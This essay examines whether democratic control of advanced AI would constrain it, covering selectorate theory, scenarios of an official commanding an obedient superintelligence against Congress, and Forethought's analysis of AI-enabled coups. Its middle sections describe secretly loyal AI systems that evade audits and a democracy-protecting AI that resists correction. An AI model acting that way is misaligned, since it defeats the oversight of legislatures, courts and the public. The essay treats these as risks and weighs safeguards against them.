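# Whether democratic control of an advanced AI would constrain it and benefit everyone

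## What democratic control of an AI means and what it is expected to achieve

Many people expect an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to be safer and fairer if a democracy controls it. They reason that voters can remove a government that misuses the AI, and that a government that fears removal has a reason to share what the AI produces. This expectation conflates three claims.

The constraint claim is that elections, courts and legislatures would limit what an AI system and the people who direct it can do. The benefit claim is that people with a vote would receive a real share of what the system produces. The generalisation claim is that fair treatment of voters would extend to outsiders, meaning everyone the system affects who has no vote over it. Outsiders are mainly foreigners, though some arguments also count future people, animals and digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences).

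Any of these can hold without the others. Courts might keep a government within the law while a few shareholders collect nearly all the profit. A president whom nobody can remove might still pay every citizen a generous dividend. Voters can also benefit from a system that does nothing for people abroad, or that the voters' army uses against those people. The generalisation claim therefore matters to the question, debated on a forum in April 2025, of whether foreigners should prefer an American AI to a Chinese one.

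All three claims concern results, but some people want democratic control for the sake of legitimacy. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) distinguish these two reasons when they ask who should choose the values that an AI follows. If experts choose, the AI may impose contested values on people who reasonably reject them, and that could be wrong even if everyone ended up better off. The argument from results is that people know their own interests better than experts do. Steingrüber and Baum think this argument needs more work, partly because people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests.

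### Four things that people call democratic

Much confusion comes from the word itself, which covers at least four arrangements.

In the most direct form of democratic control, a democratic government owns or commands the AI system. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal favour a version of this called a "public option", a capable developer that serves only the public interest and works alongside private companies.

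A democracy can also leave development to private companies and bind them by law, as the European Union did with its AI Act of 2024. The law can even prohibit development. Lazar and Pascal point to human cloning as a technology that societies chose to slow or stop, and they want the public to decide whether anyone should build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as a system that performs every human cognitive function at least as well as the median person.

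Public input into a model's behaviour is a more modest arrangement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) gives two early examples. In Collective Constitutional AI, the AI company Anthropic asked members of the public to help write a chatbot's principles. In the Community Forums, Meta asked groups of people to deliberate.

Finally, "democratic" can just mean that many people have access. When Meta opened one of its language models to researchers around the world, it called the release "democratizing AI", as New Global Politics recounts. The blogger Michael Dickens (2026) also uses the word this way in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, and distinguishes wide access from an AI that a democratic government runs and from one that takes its instructions from a popular vote.

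Lazar and Pascal distinguish sharply between democratic inputs and democratic control. Whoever accepts inputs has already set the agenda and decided where inputs are welcome. A company might ask the public how a chatbot should discuss religion but never ask which data to train it on or whether to build its successor. Lazar and Pascal expect returns on tens of billions of dollars of investment to take priority over the public interest when the two conflict.

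In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify openings for collective decisions at every stage of AI development, including whether to use AI for a given purpose, how to collect and label data, and which training objective to choose. They also observe that a small number of people still make many of the consequential choices. Even a well-designed vote does not give the public control if the developer is free to disregard the result.

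Democratic control here means that institutions answerable to voters direct an AI system through ownership, command or binding law. Public input does not qualify, because a company can ignore it. Wide access does not qualify either, because being able to use a model gives a person no say over what anyone else does with a stronger one.

Voters can control an AI without it treating all of them fairly. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim and that votes on every building project. If the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, they will probably lose the vote. Masley contrasts this "homogenizing" democracy with pluralist democracy, in which rules and norms stop the majority from imposing its vision of the good life. The claim that democratic control would constrain an AI therefore depends on courts and rights as well as elections,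 since a majority might want the AI to do what a minority most fears.

### What an electoral check needs

An electoral check is the limit on rulers that comes from voters' power to remove them. It works in steps, and if any step fails, the check fails.

Elections can push politicians towards what voters want, but Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, notes that the push is only as strong as voters' ability to link outcomes to politicians' actions, which depends on the quality of the media, among other things. Elections therefore can't check a ruler's secret uses of an AI system, because voters can't punish orders they don't know about.

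Voters must have a real chance to remove the ruler, which requires more than holding elections. *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* quotes the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Aziz Huq, who list civil and political rights, neutral election administration, and a stable, public body of law.

Last, officials, soldiers and courts must obey the result. This step is the hardest to explain, because no higher authority enforces a country's elections. In his 1999 essay *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, Przeworski calls it a miracle that people with guns obey people without them. He argues that this happens because rival parties expect to take turns in power. Losers accept defeat because they may win next time, and winners hold the next election because refusing could start a fight.

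Fearon puts a version of this reasoning into a small model. Two parties can either share power through elections or fight once for permanent control. Let *p* be a party's chance of winning any given election, *q* its chance of winning the fight, and α the share of the country's wealth that the fight would destroy. Elections then give the party *p* of the prize in an average period, and fighting gives it (1 − α)*q*. The party prefers elections only if

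*p* ≥ (1 − α)*q*.

If a fight would destroy 30% of the wealth, a party with an even chance of winning it will accept elections as long as it expects to win at least 35% of them. A party that is certain to win the fight will accept elections only if it expects to win at least 70%. The same condition applies to its opponent, so peace requires each side's electoral strength to roughly match its military strength.

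Fearon does not think this explains elections, since a coin toss would share power just as well. In his account, each citizen sees only a little of what the ruler does, and nobody wants to protest alone. When an election is cancelled or blatantly rigged, everyone sees it at once, so each citizen has reason to expect others to protest too. The vote count also combines what millions of people privately know about the ruler's performance. In both accounts, a defeated ruler leaves because staying would provoke resistance that might succeed.

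That foundation could weaken. For Przeworski, an election result is partly a forecast of who would win a civil war, and it stops being one "once physical force diverges from sheer numbers", as happens when war becomes professional and technical. But rich democracies have already survived a good deal of this divergence. Armies became professional long ago, and Przeworski himself reports that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per head above $6,055 (in 1985 dollars), Argentina's level in 1976. One plausible reason is that even a professional army consists of people, who can refuse an order.

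### Why elected rulers serve voters at all

The claim that democratic control of an AI would benefit everyone depends on elected rulers having a motive to spend money on the public. Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors developed, offers a motive that does not depend on good character. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) assumes only that leaders want to stay in office. The selectorate is the set of people with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smaller set whose support the leader must keep to stay in power. In a mass democracy, the winning coalition consists of millions of voters. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, it consisted of the Republican Guard and his own clan, even though every adult could vote, according to *Political Competition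 and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001).

Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes, monopolies and protection from the law, or with public goods, such as clean water and honest courts, which benefit everyone in the country. Which works better depends on how many supporters the leader needs. Suppose the leader of a country of 10 million people has $1 billion to spend, and spending it on public goods would provide benefits worth $500 to each resident. A leader who needs 50 supporters can give each of them $20 million instead, so private goods are the better way to keep them loyal. A leader who needs 5 million supporters can give each only $200 in cash, so public goods work better. The two are equal at 2 million supporters, because the cash would then also come to $500 each.

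The size of the coalition relative to the selectorate also matters. If 50 people keep the leader in power and 5 million others could replace them, a supporter who defects to a rival has almost no assurance of a place in the rival's coalition, and so stays loyal even to a bad ruler. A leader who cares only about keeping office does best with universal suffrage and rigged elections. Real democracies can drift partway towards this. In many Indian constituencies, a local patron can deliver a bloc of votes, so party leaders need to satisfy a few patrons more than the many voters behind them.

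The evidence for the theory is decent but contested. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) re-ran the main statistical tests and found that the original method had the same effect as leaving democracy out of the analysis. With the method corrected, 33 of 70 published results lost statistical significance or reversed. One headline estimate, that the largest coalitions add almost 13.5 years to life expectancy, was more than four times too high. The theory's creators accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests without it. *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008) reported the predicted effect for 28 of 31 public and private goods. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) introduced a measure that generally explained government provision better than eight standard measures of regime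 type. The direction of the effect looks fairly secure, but its size is uncertain and much of the support comes from the theory's own creators.

Another objection is theoretical and concerns outsiders. Selectorate theory predicts that leaders who need broad support will provide public goods. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, show that this prediction depends on a few modelling choices which the theory's core assumptions do not justify. Such leaders may instead provide club goods, which members of a group share and everyone else goes without. An AI dividend for citizens only would be a club good. Leaders do not need foreigners' support, so seeking support gives them no reason to include foreigners. Dickens makes a related point that liberal rights have done little for farm animals, and that beings who cannot assert rights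 do not benefit automatically. If the generalisation claim is true, it must be for some reason other than the pursuit of votes.

Whether democratic control would benefit everyone also depends on where a government's money comes from. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, divide revenue into taxes, which rise when healthy and informed citizens produce more, and "free" resources such as oil income and foreign aid, which need little work from citizens. Under threat of revolution, governments without much free revenue tended to provide more public goods and to democratise, while those that had it cut public goods and were more likely to turn authoritarian. An AI that did most of a country's work could bring in free revenue of this kind. Nobody has observed that case, and oil is an imperfect guide to it. But *Tearing at the Seams?*, a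 review of explanations for the rise and endurance of modern democracies, also ranks the large-scale automation of labour among the greatest threats to democracy.

### Superintelligence and dominant systems

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. A dominant system is an AI that gives whoever directs it enough power to defeat or ignore all opposition. Several rival states could have superintelligence of similar strength without any of them having a dominant system. Dickens describes a dominant system as a new generation of AI strong enough to defeat all the earlier systems combined. His tentative plan for preserving liberty is to keep every advance smaller than that and to distribute each new model to everyone before building the next. He gives the plan perhaps a 1–10% chance of preventing a developer from keeping the best AI for itself.

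No dominant system exists as of December 2026. Today's AI models come from competing developers, and every government that uses them still depends on people to staff its army, run its offices and pay its taxes. In one much-discussed scenario, a government project gains a dominant system before anyone can oppose it. In Fearon's condition, *q* would then equal 1 because the ruling party would be certain to win a fight, and α would be close to zero if it could win with almost no destruction. The party would then have a material reason to respect elections only if it were almost certain to win them. The threat of resistance would no longer restrain it, though conscience or habit might.

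The check could also weaken without a coup. According to Qureshi's summary, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, expects that elections, law and the threat of strikes might formally remain but lose their effect once elites no longer need human labour, even for the largest projects. Lazar and Pascal fear that people would give up control voluntarily. If AGI governs better than people do, officials and voters will be tempted to let it enforce the rules, then write them, and eventually set priorities. Elected bodies would keep the legal power to overrule the system, but long experience with automation suggests to them that people would fail to use it.

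## A government project that reaches superintelligence first

In April 2026 Michael Dickens described how an elected government could lose control of an AI it had built. In his scenario, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develops the first superintelligence. The system works as its makers intended and obeys the head of the programme, who then decides to seize power. Dickens uses DARPA as a stand-in for whoever develops superintelligence first, and thinks the government would more likely take the system from a private company on a pretext of national security.

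The president orders the army to capture the agency's data centres, and the AI defeats the army. Congress passes a law requiring the agency to hand over the AI, and the agency refuses. Congress commands no troops, so it can do even less than the president. From then on, elections, courts and civil liberties survive only if the head of the programme chooses to keep them. Dickens expects much the same result by default whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds the first superintelligence, and discusses two ways to avoid it.

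*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that one party can have it while another has lost it. In this scenario, the head of the programme has control of the AI and Congress has lost it. People who worry about losing control of AI usually have in mind a different problem, a system that no human can direct. Better techniques for making an AI obey its operator would not help Congress, because the operator here is the head of the programme.

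### The argument in steps

Dickens's reasoning rests on four premises.

1. A US agency builds a superintelligence while nobody else has a system of similar strength.
2. The system obeys the head of the agency, even against the president, Congress and the courts.
3. Whoever commands the system can defeat all opposition, including the US military.
4. Laws and orders bind a powerful person only if someone could force that person to comply.

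It follows that democratic institutions limit the head of the agency only for as long as the head lets them.

This conclusion holds even if the head of the agency means no harm. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) applies the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom to very capable AI. For Pettit, people are free only if nobody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, whether or not anyone uses it. Americans would not be free by that standard even if the head attended every congressional hearing. Dickens's prediction of dictatorship, however, also requires that the head or some successor would want to use the power.

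The argument depends most on the premise that the system could defeat all opposition. If it could not, the president could dismiss a disobedient head and the police could arrest them. Dickens does not argue for the premise at length, but refers readers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could defeat humanity. Dickens thinks the same reasons apply to a superintelligence that obeys a person.

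That seems fair about ability, but it leaves out timing. A newly built system runs in data centres that need electricity, cooling and repairs, all of which other people supply. On its first day, the army could probably still cut the power. The premise becomes plausible later, once the system directs machines of its own or the government has come to rely on it. Much therefore depends on whether a small group could reach that stage without anyone stopping it.

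### How a ruler could stop needing other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, tries to explain how AI could make a coup possible. It starts from the premise that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but established democracies rarely experience even an attempt. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say this is because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

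AI that outperforms the best human experts could end this dependence in several ways. The simplest is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A leader might want one even without planning a coup. Heads of state often command the armed forces, so they have a respectable reason to ask that military AI follow their orders, and fear of a foreign rival could rush the decision. An army might then deploy machines trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone having settled which comes first when the two conflict. This would matter even if the army automated only some of its forces, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

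An AI system might also appear to serve the army that bought it while secretly serving an executive or official at the project that built it. Forethought judged in April 2025 that building such a system unnoticed would be very difficult because the work needed many skilled people. It would become easier if AI did most of the work of developing AI and few humans were watching.

Finally, a few people could keep the best systems for themselves. The expense of frontier development already limits the number of projects, and Forethought expects rising costs, faster progress or a government merger to reduce it further. Access could also narrow within each project. Managers will have good safety reasons to restrict dangerous capabilities, but a chief executive or senior official could demand an exemption. Researchers who now need access to do their jobs would lose it if AI replaced them.

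Forethought uses an invented case, similar to Dickens's, to show how these risks can combine. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into one project and gives its director broad authority. The director gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to the director. The director fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology and arranges for future systems to be secretly loyal as well. The armed forces buy these systems. When the president later tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director already controls the military's AI systems.

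In Dickens's version the crisis begins when an official refuses an order, but in Forethought's version the official refuses only once it is safe. The institutions had failed years earlier, when nobody stopped the director from replacing the staff. Forethought's version is more believable because a lone computer program never has to fight an army that is ready for it, and it also gives a democracy more chances to intervene.

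The argument is about AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, and the scenarios illustrate it without providing evidence for it. There is good historical evidence that rulers depend on many people, but the claim that AI could replace enough of those people is a forecast.

### Why separate checks could fail together

Democracies protect themselves with several checks, so a court can stop an abuse that the legislature missed. This works well only if the checks tend to fail independently. Suppose each of three checks has a one-in-ten chance of missing an abuse. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same source of information, and that source is wrong one time in ten, they will all miss it one time in ten.

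Rost argues that a superintelligent authority would make now-independent checks depend on the authority itself. Today, even if a central bank's reasoning is opaque, a legislative committee can question its leaders and politicians can replace them. They can use these powers sensibly because their own economists can tell whether the bank has met its inflation target. If overseers could not judge an institution's work for themselves, they would not know which answers to believe or when to impose a penalty, so transparency, questioning and sanctions would all weaken. Rost finds the same dependence in legitimacy, which requires that citizens can follow the reasons for a decision, and in freedom from domination, which requires that they can contest it.

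Rost is writing about an AI that itself holds public authority, whereas Dickens's AI obeys a human. Only part of Rost's argument applies to Dickens's case, because senators understand human ambition well enough and a human official can go to prison. Congress, the courts and inspectors would still all need to know what the agency's AI can do and whom it obeys. If they could learn this only from that AI, they would all depend on a single source that the agency controls. Forethought makes a similar point about a single national project. The project would understand hidden loyalties so much better than everyone else that outsiders could not check its systems, and its internal auditors would have to use AI that might itself be disloyal.

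How bad this is depends on why the AI is hard to understand. Better tools could restore the checks if that is all overseers lack, but not if the AI's reasoning is beyond human minds altogether. Rost thinks we should expect the second case from an AI whose advantage lies in thinking in ways that humans can't. That may be too pessimistic for Congress's narrower task. An inspector doesn't need to follow every step of a system's reasoning to find out whether it would obey an unlawful order, just as a voter doesn't need to understand monetary policy to notice inflation.

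### Objections and replies

US agencies have a long habit of obeying elected leaders, which makes an open mutiny by an agency unlikely. The scientists who built the atomic bomb did not use it to take over, and DARPA would probably hand a superintelligence to the government as soon as it realised what it had. However, this habit depends on thousands of employees who would notice and resist a colleague's bid for power, and Forethought worries that AI would replace them.

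An obedient agency also doesn't protect against a disloyal president. If DARPA gives the White House control, the president commands a system that can defeat all opposition, and Congress and the courts are no better off than if DARPA had kept it. Agency culture supports the president's authority over the agency but does much less to limit the president's own power, and the constraint claim requires that limit.

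The government might also step in before any project became too strong. It would have the means, because the army can take the data centre until the AI can defeat the army. But it would need to know when to act, and when Forethought published its analysis, no rule required developers to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally. A government project is easier for the government to inspect, though official secrecy could keep most of Congress from learning about it. The officials who stepped in would normally work for the president, so early intervention preserves democratic control only if the legislature and courts also gain some power over the project.

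Several AI systems might keep one another in check, so that, in terms of Fearon's model of elections, no party could be certain of winning a fight. But this would protect American democracy only if different Americans controlled the systems. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of cooperating agents instead of one general-purpose mind. If a million agents all obeyed the same official, that official would still have a dominant system. An equally strong Chinese AI might stop a US official from conquering China, but it would not make that official obey Congress.

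Forethought accepts that the risk is much higher with a single leading project, but does not think competition removes it. Executives at several companies could each have a private army of AI workers, or a president could push all the companies to supply loyal systems. Competition does make it easier for one company's AI to monitor another's, and for a government to change suppliers if something looks wrong.

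Progress might also be slow enough for others to keep up. This is one of Dickens's two possible solutions, in which AI advances in small steps that everyone shares. Dickens doubts that this sharing would happen, because the best models need increasingly expensive supercomputers and developers have strong commercial reasons not to give the models away. Wide distribution would also give powerful systems to people who might misuse or fail to control them, and Dickens thinks this risk probably outweighs the benefit.

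A slower pace could come from policy as well as luck. Cofounders and chief scientists of several leading AI companies, along with the chief executive of Anthropic, have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In asking for this, the signatories acknowledge that those tools do not yet exist.

### Whether one project could pull far ahead

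Much of the disagreement is about how large a lead one project could gain. The usual reason to expect a large lead is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next system. Suppose one project is three months behind another and both advance at the same speed. If the leader's AI then makes its research ten times faster, the leader will make thirty months' worth of progress at the old speed before the follower reaches the point where the acceleration began. That difference in ability might decide a war, even though the follower is still only three months behind on the calendar.

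The latest evidence is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not accelerated significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

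The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression the following month. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He also credited it with improving the lab's standing among its competitors, according to Faridi (2026) in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*.

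The two statements can both be true. Recursive self-improvement here covers any AI help with designing, training and debugging a successor. Such help could account for much of a lab's progress without making overall progress accelerate, for instance if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The October report is better evidence on acceleration because it contains measurements, whereas the interview is one executive's judgement of causes. But the interview is more recent, and if AI assistance has moved one lab up among its rivals, that assistance already affects which lab leads.

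Other companies describe a similar position. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, which speeds up its work. It adds that no system can yet design and build its successor alone and that this is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. The technology site TNW reports that DeepMind's strategy chief, Sekhon, links the industry's enormous spending to full self-improvement, which executives imply could arrive around 2027 or 2028. TNW calls this a research hope and says there are real doubts about it.

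Many organisations are trying to build AI that can improve itself. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. A company called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue the same goal, and Google is backing another, Discovery Loop, that plans to start by improving its own AI. This competition makes it less likely that one project will reach superintelligence long before the others. But it is weak evidence about what happens afterwards, because a lead of a few months could matter far more then than it does now.

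None of this evidence concerns a government project, which could get ahead by a different route. A government could merge the leading companies, pool their chips and forbid competitors, and Forethought thinks this could create a lead of many years. So a political decision could leave one project without a rival, even if AI research never accelerates. Elected officials would make that decision, so voters and legislatures have more influence over it than over the speed of technical progress.

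### What could keep the project answerable

The most direct remedy is to change whom the AI obeys. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that AI agents with government power should refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to a person and have no independent commitment to the law. One example comes from a Supreme Court dissent by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who imagined a president ordering a Navy special forces team to assassinate a political rival. Human members of the team would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, but the threat of prison would not deter an AI. Smaller abuses matter too, such as a tax agency's AI that could pick the president's opponents for audits and leave no record that it had done so on purpose.

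The idea that AI agents should obey the law has an old basis in the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. That law developed on the assumption that agents must obey the law themselves, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). But the law today imposes duties only on persons, so strictly speaking an AI cannot break it. The lawyers O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties without necessarily having rights. Congress could then refuse to pay for government AI agents until the executive had shown, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan care most about agents that do surveillance, policing, prosecution and imprisonment.

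Punishing officials afterwards would be a poor substitute. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that government officials often have immunity from lawsuits, that their employers may pay the damages, and that a president can pardon crimes. The more than forty scholars at the workshop disagreed about whether liability would be enough to restrain private companies, but few disputed that it would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

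A law-following AI would change the outcome of Dickens's scenario, because it would refuse to help the head of the agency resist once Congress had ordered the handover. The AI would first have to recognise what the law requires, which looks achievable. O'Keefe and colleagues note that an OpenAI model earned several A+ grades in law school exams in spring 2025, while a 2022 model had earned no better than a B. It is harder to make sure that the AI obeys the law when nobody is watching, and that nobody has built in a secret way to override it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list both among the unsolved problems.

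The law may also be unclear when it matters most. In a constitutional crisis, the president and Congress might each claim the law was on their side, and the AI would have to choose. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan expect a dispute over whether Congress can impose such a requirement, since presidents claim authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that acts that are harmless when a human does them might do serious damage at an AI's speed and scale. A ruler can also dismantle checks on power legally, and an AI constrained only by the law would help the ruler do so. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues call their full-length account only a first step.

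Forethought therefore wants law-following AI alongside measures that divide power. One is to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that no supplier with a hidden agenda could control enough of the army to stage a coup. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different projects to design their products, because otherwise one disloyal project could compromise them all. That would be hard with a single national AI project. Such a project might reduce racing between developers and protect better against theft, so Forethought does not reject it outright. It recommends against merging projects unless other risks make that necessary. If they do merge, it recommends letting several organisations sell access to the resulting systems.

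A second measure gives the legislature and courts their own access to powerful AI. Forethought would share most strategic and analytical abilities widely, including with representatives of every major party. It would restrict weapons research and have several public bodies oversee it, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders to autonomous weapons. Independent access to AI is the best answer to Rost's worry about checks that fail together, since a congressional committee with its own capable AI could judge the agency's claims for itself. The committee would need a system from a different developer, or at least one that outsiders had verified, to avoid relying on the agency's own unverified AI.

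Outside audits could test whether a system is secretly loyal to someone. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code used to build it. The audits would have to begin inside the AI project, well before an army buys the system, because by then a disloyal system could already have influenced its successors. Auditors also need to keep up technically, because they may miss a secret loyalty if the project's AI is much better than theirs.

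A leader determined to seize power might remove any of these safeguards. Forethought replies that many people who would take a chance to seize power wouldn't work for years to create one. A president can't rewrite a supplier's contract alone, and cancelling audits or shutting Congress out would warn everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar believe countermeasures could make the risk very low if work started at once. Dickens is much less hopeful, partly because the three are discussing the years before anyone has a dominant system, when refusing to cooperate still works, and his scenario begins after that.

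### Correcting an AI that protects democracy

Dickens's other way out is an AI that protects liberal democracy itself and refuses any order to violate people's civil liberties. This creates a dilemma about whether the AI should be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown even when it has reasons to resist. Corrigibility is valuable because it lets developers fix their mistakes. But a ruler who can correct the AI can also remove its commitment to democracy, and an AI that resists such changes will also resist them from honest engineers.

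Suppose the AI's developers told it to protect fair elections but defined them badly. The AI might treat a lawful change to the voting system as an attack on democracy and block it, and nobody could make it stop. Dickens adds that people may one day find a better form of government than liberal democracy, and that an AI that protected liberal democracy forever would prevent them from adopting it.

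One suggestion is to build a corrigible AI researcher first and have it design the AI that protects democracy. This might reduce technical mistakes, but it does not settle who is in charge, because whoever commands the researcher decides what it builds.

A law-following AI can refuse an order to attack Congress and still let people switch it off or retrain it. The danger is then that whoever can retrain it could remove its limits. Forethought suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons should act only on orders that several people have approved, and a democracy could apply the same rule to retraining. If any change needed the consent of the president, a congressional committee and a court, no single ruler could remove the AI's limits, but the three could still fix a mistake together. They would have to agree that it was a mistake, and the system enforcing the rule would have to be secure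 against the people who run the project.

An off-switch is less dangerous to share than the power to retrain, because turning off an AI army does not give a person control of it. Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have human-controlled off-switches that do not depend on the AI's own judgement. But a country that relied on AI for its defence might not dare to use them.

Whatever the design, a small group would control how the AI is trained. Dickens hopes this group would not yet be strong enough to refuse oversight. Laws could then require the group to open the training to public audit and to train the AI to value liberal democracy. Dickens admits that it is far from obvious how such laws would work or how anyone would enforce them. The laws would also have to take effect while the government could still expect the project to let inspectors into the data centre.

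## American control of nuclear weapons since 1945

The nearest precedent for a democracy controlling a dominant AI system is the American atomic bomb. Only the United States had atomic bombs between July 1945, when it tested the first one, and August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Elected presidents have controlled American nuclear weapons since 1945, so there are eight decades of evidence about what Congress and voters could do about them.

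### Civilian custody

After the war Congress had to decide who would run the bomb programme. The army favoured the May-Johnson bill, which provided for military oversight. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how scientists who had built the bomb became political activists to oppose the bill. In November 1945 they formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, and the physicist Enrico Fermi warned that the country would lose its scientific lead unless research was free, according to the Nuclear Museum.

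The scientists largely won when Congress passed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, which President Harry Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The resulting Atomic Energy Act gave the programme to a commission of five civilians, who also kept the finished bombs. The armed forces could obtain one only if the president ordered the commission to hand it over. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, objected to civilians holding the weapons, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

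The Act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both houses of Congress. It had exclusive jurisdiction over all nuclear legislation, civilian and military. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* says the committee has been described as one of the most powerful in congressional history. Congress abolished it in 1977.

Civilian custody ended much sooner. Truman gave the military only nine complete weapons, starting in 1951. Under Dwight Eisenhower, new weapons were designed to be ready to use, and commanders wanted them nearby in case of a surprise attack. By January 1961 the country had more than 18,000 weapons, and the military held about 90% of them. Congress had barely changed the custody rules when it rewrote the Act in 1954, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The original law already let the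 president transfer bombs to the military, and presidents used that power to transfer nearly all of them.

### How the president came to decide alone

The 1946 Act did not say who could order a nuclear attack. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from President and the Bomb, traces the president's authority to order one to the days after Nagasaki. Truman had played little part in the decision to bomb Japan. The secretary of war approved the order, and Groves later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference". On 10 August 1945 Groves reported that the next bomb could be dropped in about a week. The army's chief of staff replied that nobody was to use it without the president's express authority. Truman told the cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

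For three years, the president's control over the use of the bomb was only a practice. In 1946 the air force general planning a nuclear strike force wrote that the decision to use it would "probably" be the president's. In May 1948 the secretary of the army asked who was empowered to use the bomb, and the State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it. That September the National Security Council gave the decision to the president in a paper, NSC-30. Two years later the White House told the press that "by law" only the president could authorise an atomic attack, although no such law existed.

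Later presidents added more rules. Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. John F. Kennedy's administration installed locks meant to stop anyone in the military from launching without the president's clearance. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in Smithsonian Magazine's *How the Presidency Took Control of America's Nuclear Arsenal* that these controls came from directives, some of them secret, so policy can change considerably from one administration to the next.

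The president still needs nobody's consent to order a nuclear launch. The secretary of defence has no veto, although many people believe the secretary must agree. Officers might refuse an order they think illegal, but they would be defying the president, since the launch procedure includes no such step.

Truman wanted to restrain military leaders, whom he suspected of regarding the bomb as an ordinary weapon. Giving one elected civilian the decision to use it was a sensible precaution against an eager general, but it did not protect against a reckless president. According to The Atlantic's *The President's Weapon* (2025), in the summer of 1974 Richard Nixon, drinking heavily and facing impeachment, told members of Congress that he could pick up a telephone and millions of people would be dead in 25 minutes. His defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check any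 unusual order with him first, though he had no legal power to require this.

### What Congress and voters decided

Congress had much more influence over the weapons than over their use. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, van Buuren notes that Congress approved the defence budgets and helped determine what kinds of weapon the country had, which limited what a president could do with them. But only the president could decide whether to launch a particular attack.

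Voters knew little about decisions on nuclear weapons, and what they did learn came out largely by accident. Most members of Congress did not know during the war that they were funding an atomic bomb. Officials and scientists first argued in secret over whether to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the public heard of it in November 1949 because a senator mentioned it on television. In February 1960 the Joint Committee met in secret to discuss the custody of weapons and their transfer to NATO allies, and a well-informed story appeared in a New York newspaper the next morning. Ramey, in *The JCAE and the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, recalls that the president then discussed the subject in public and the committee's chairman felt obliged to issue a statement.

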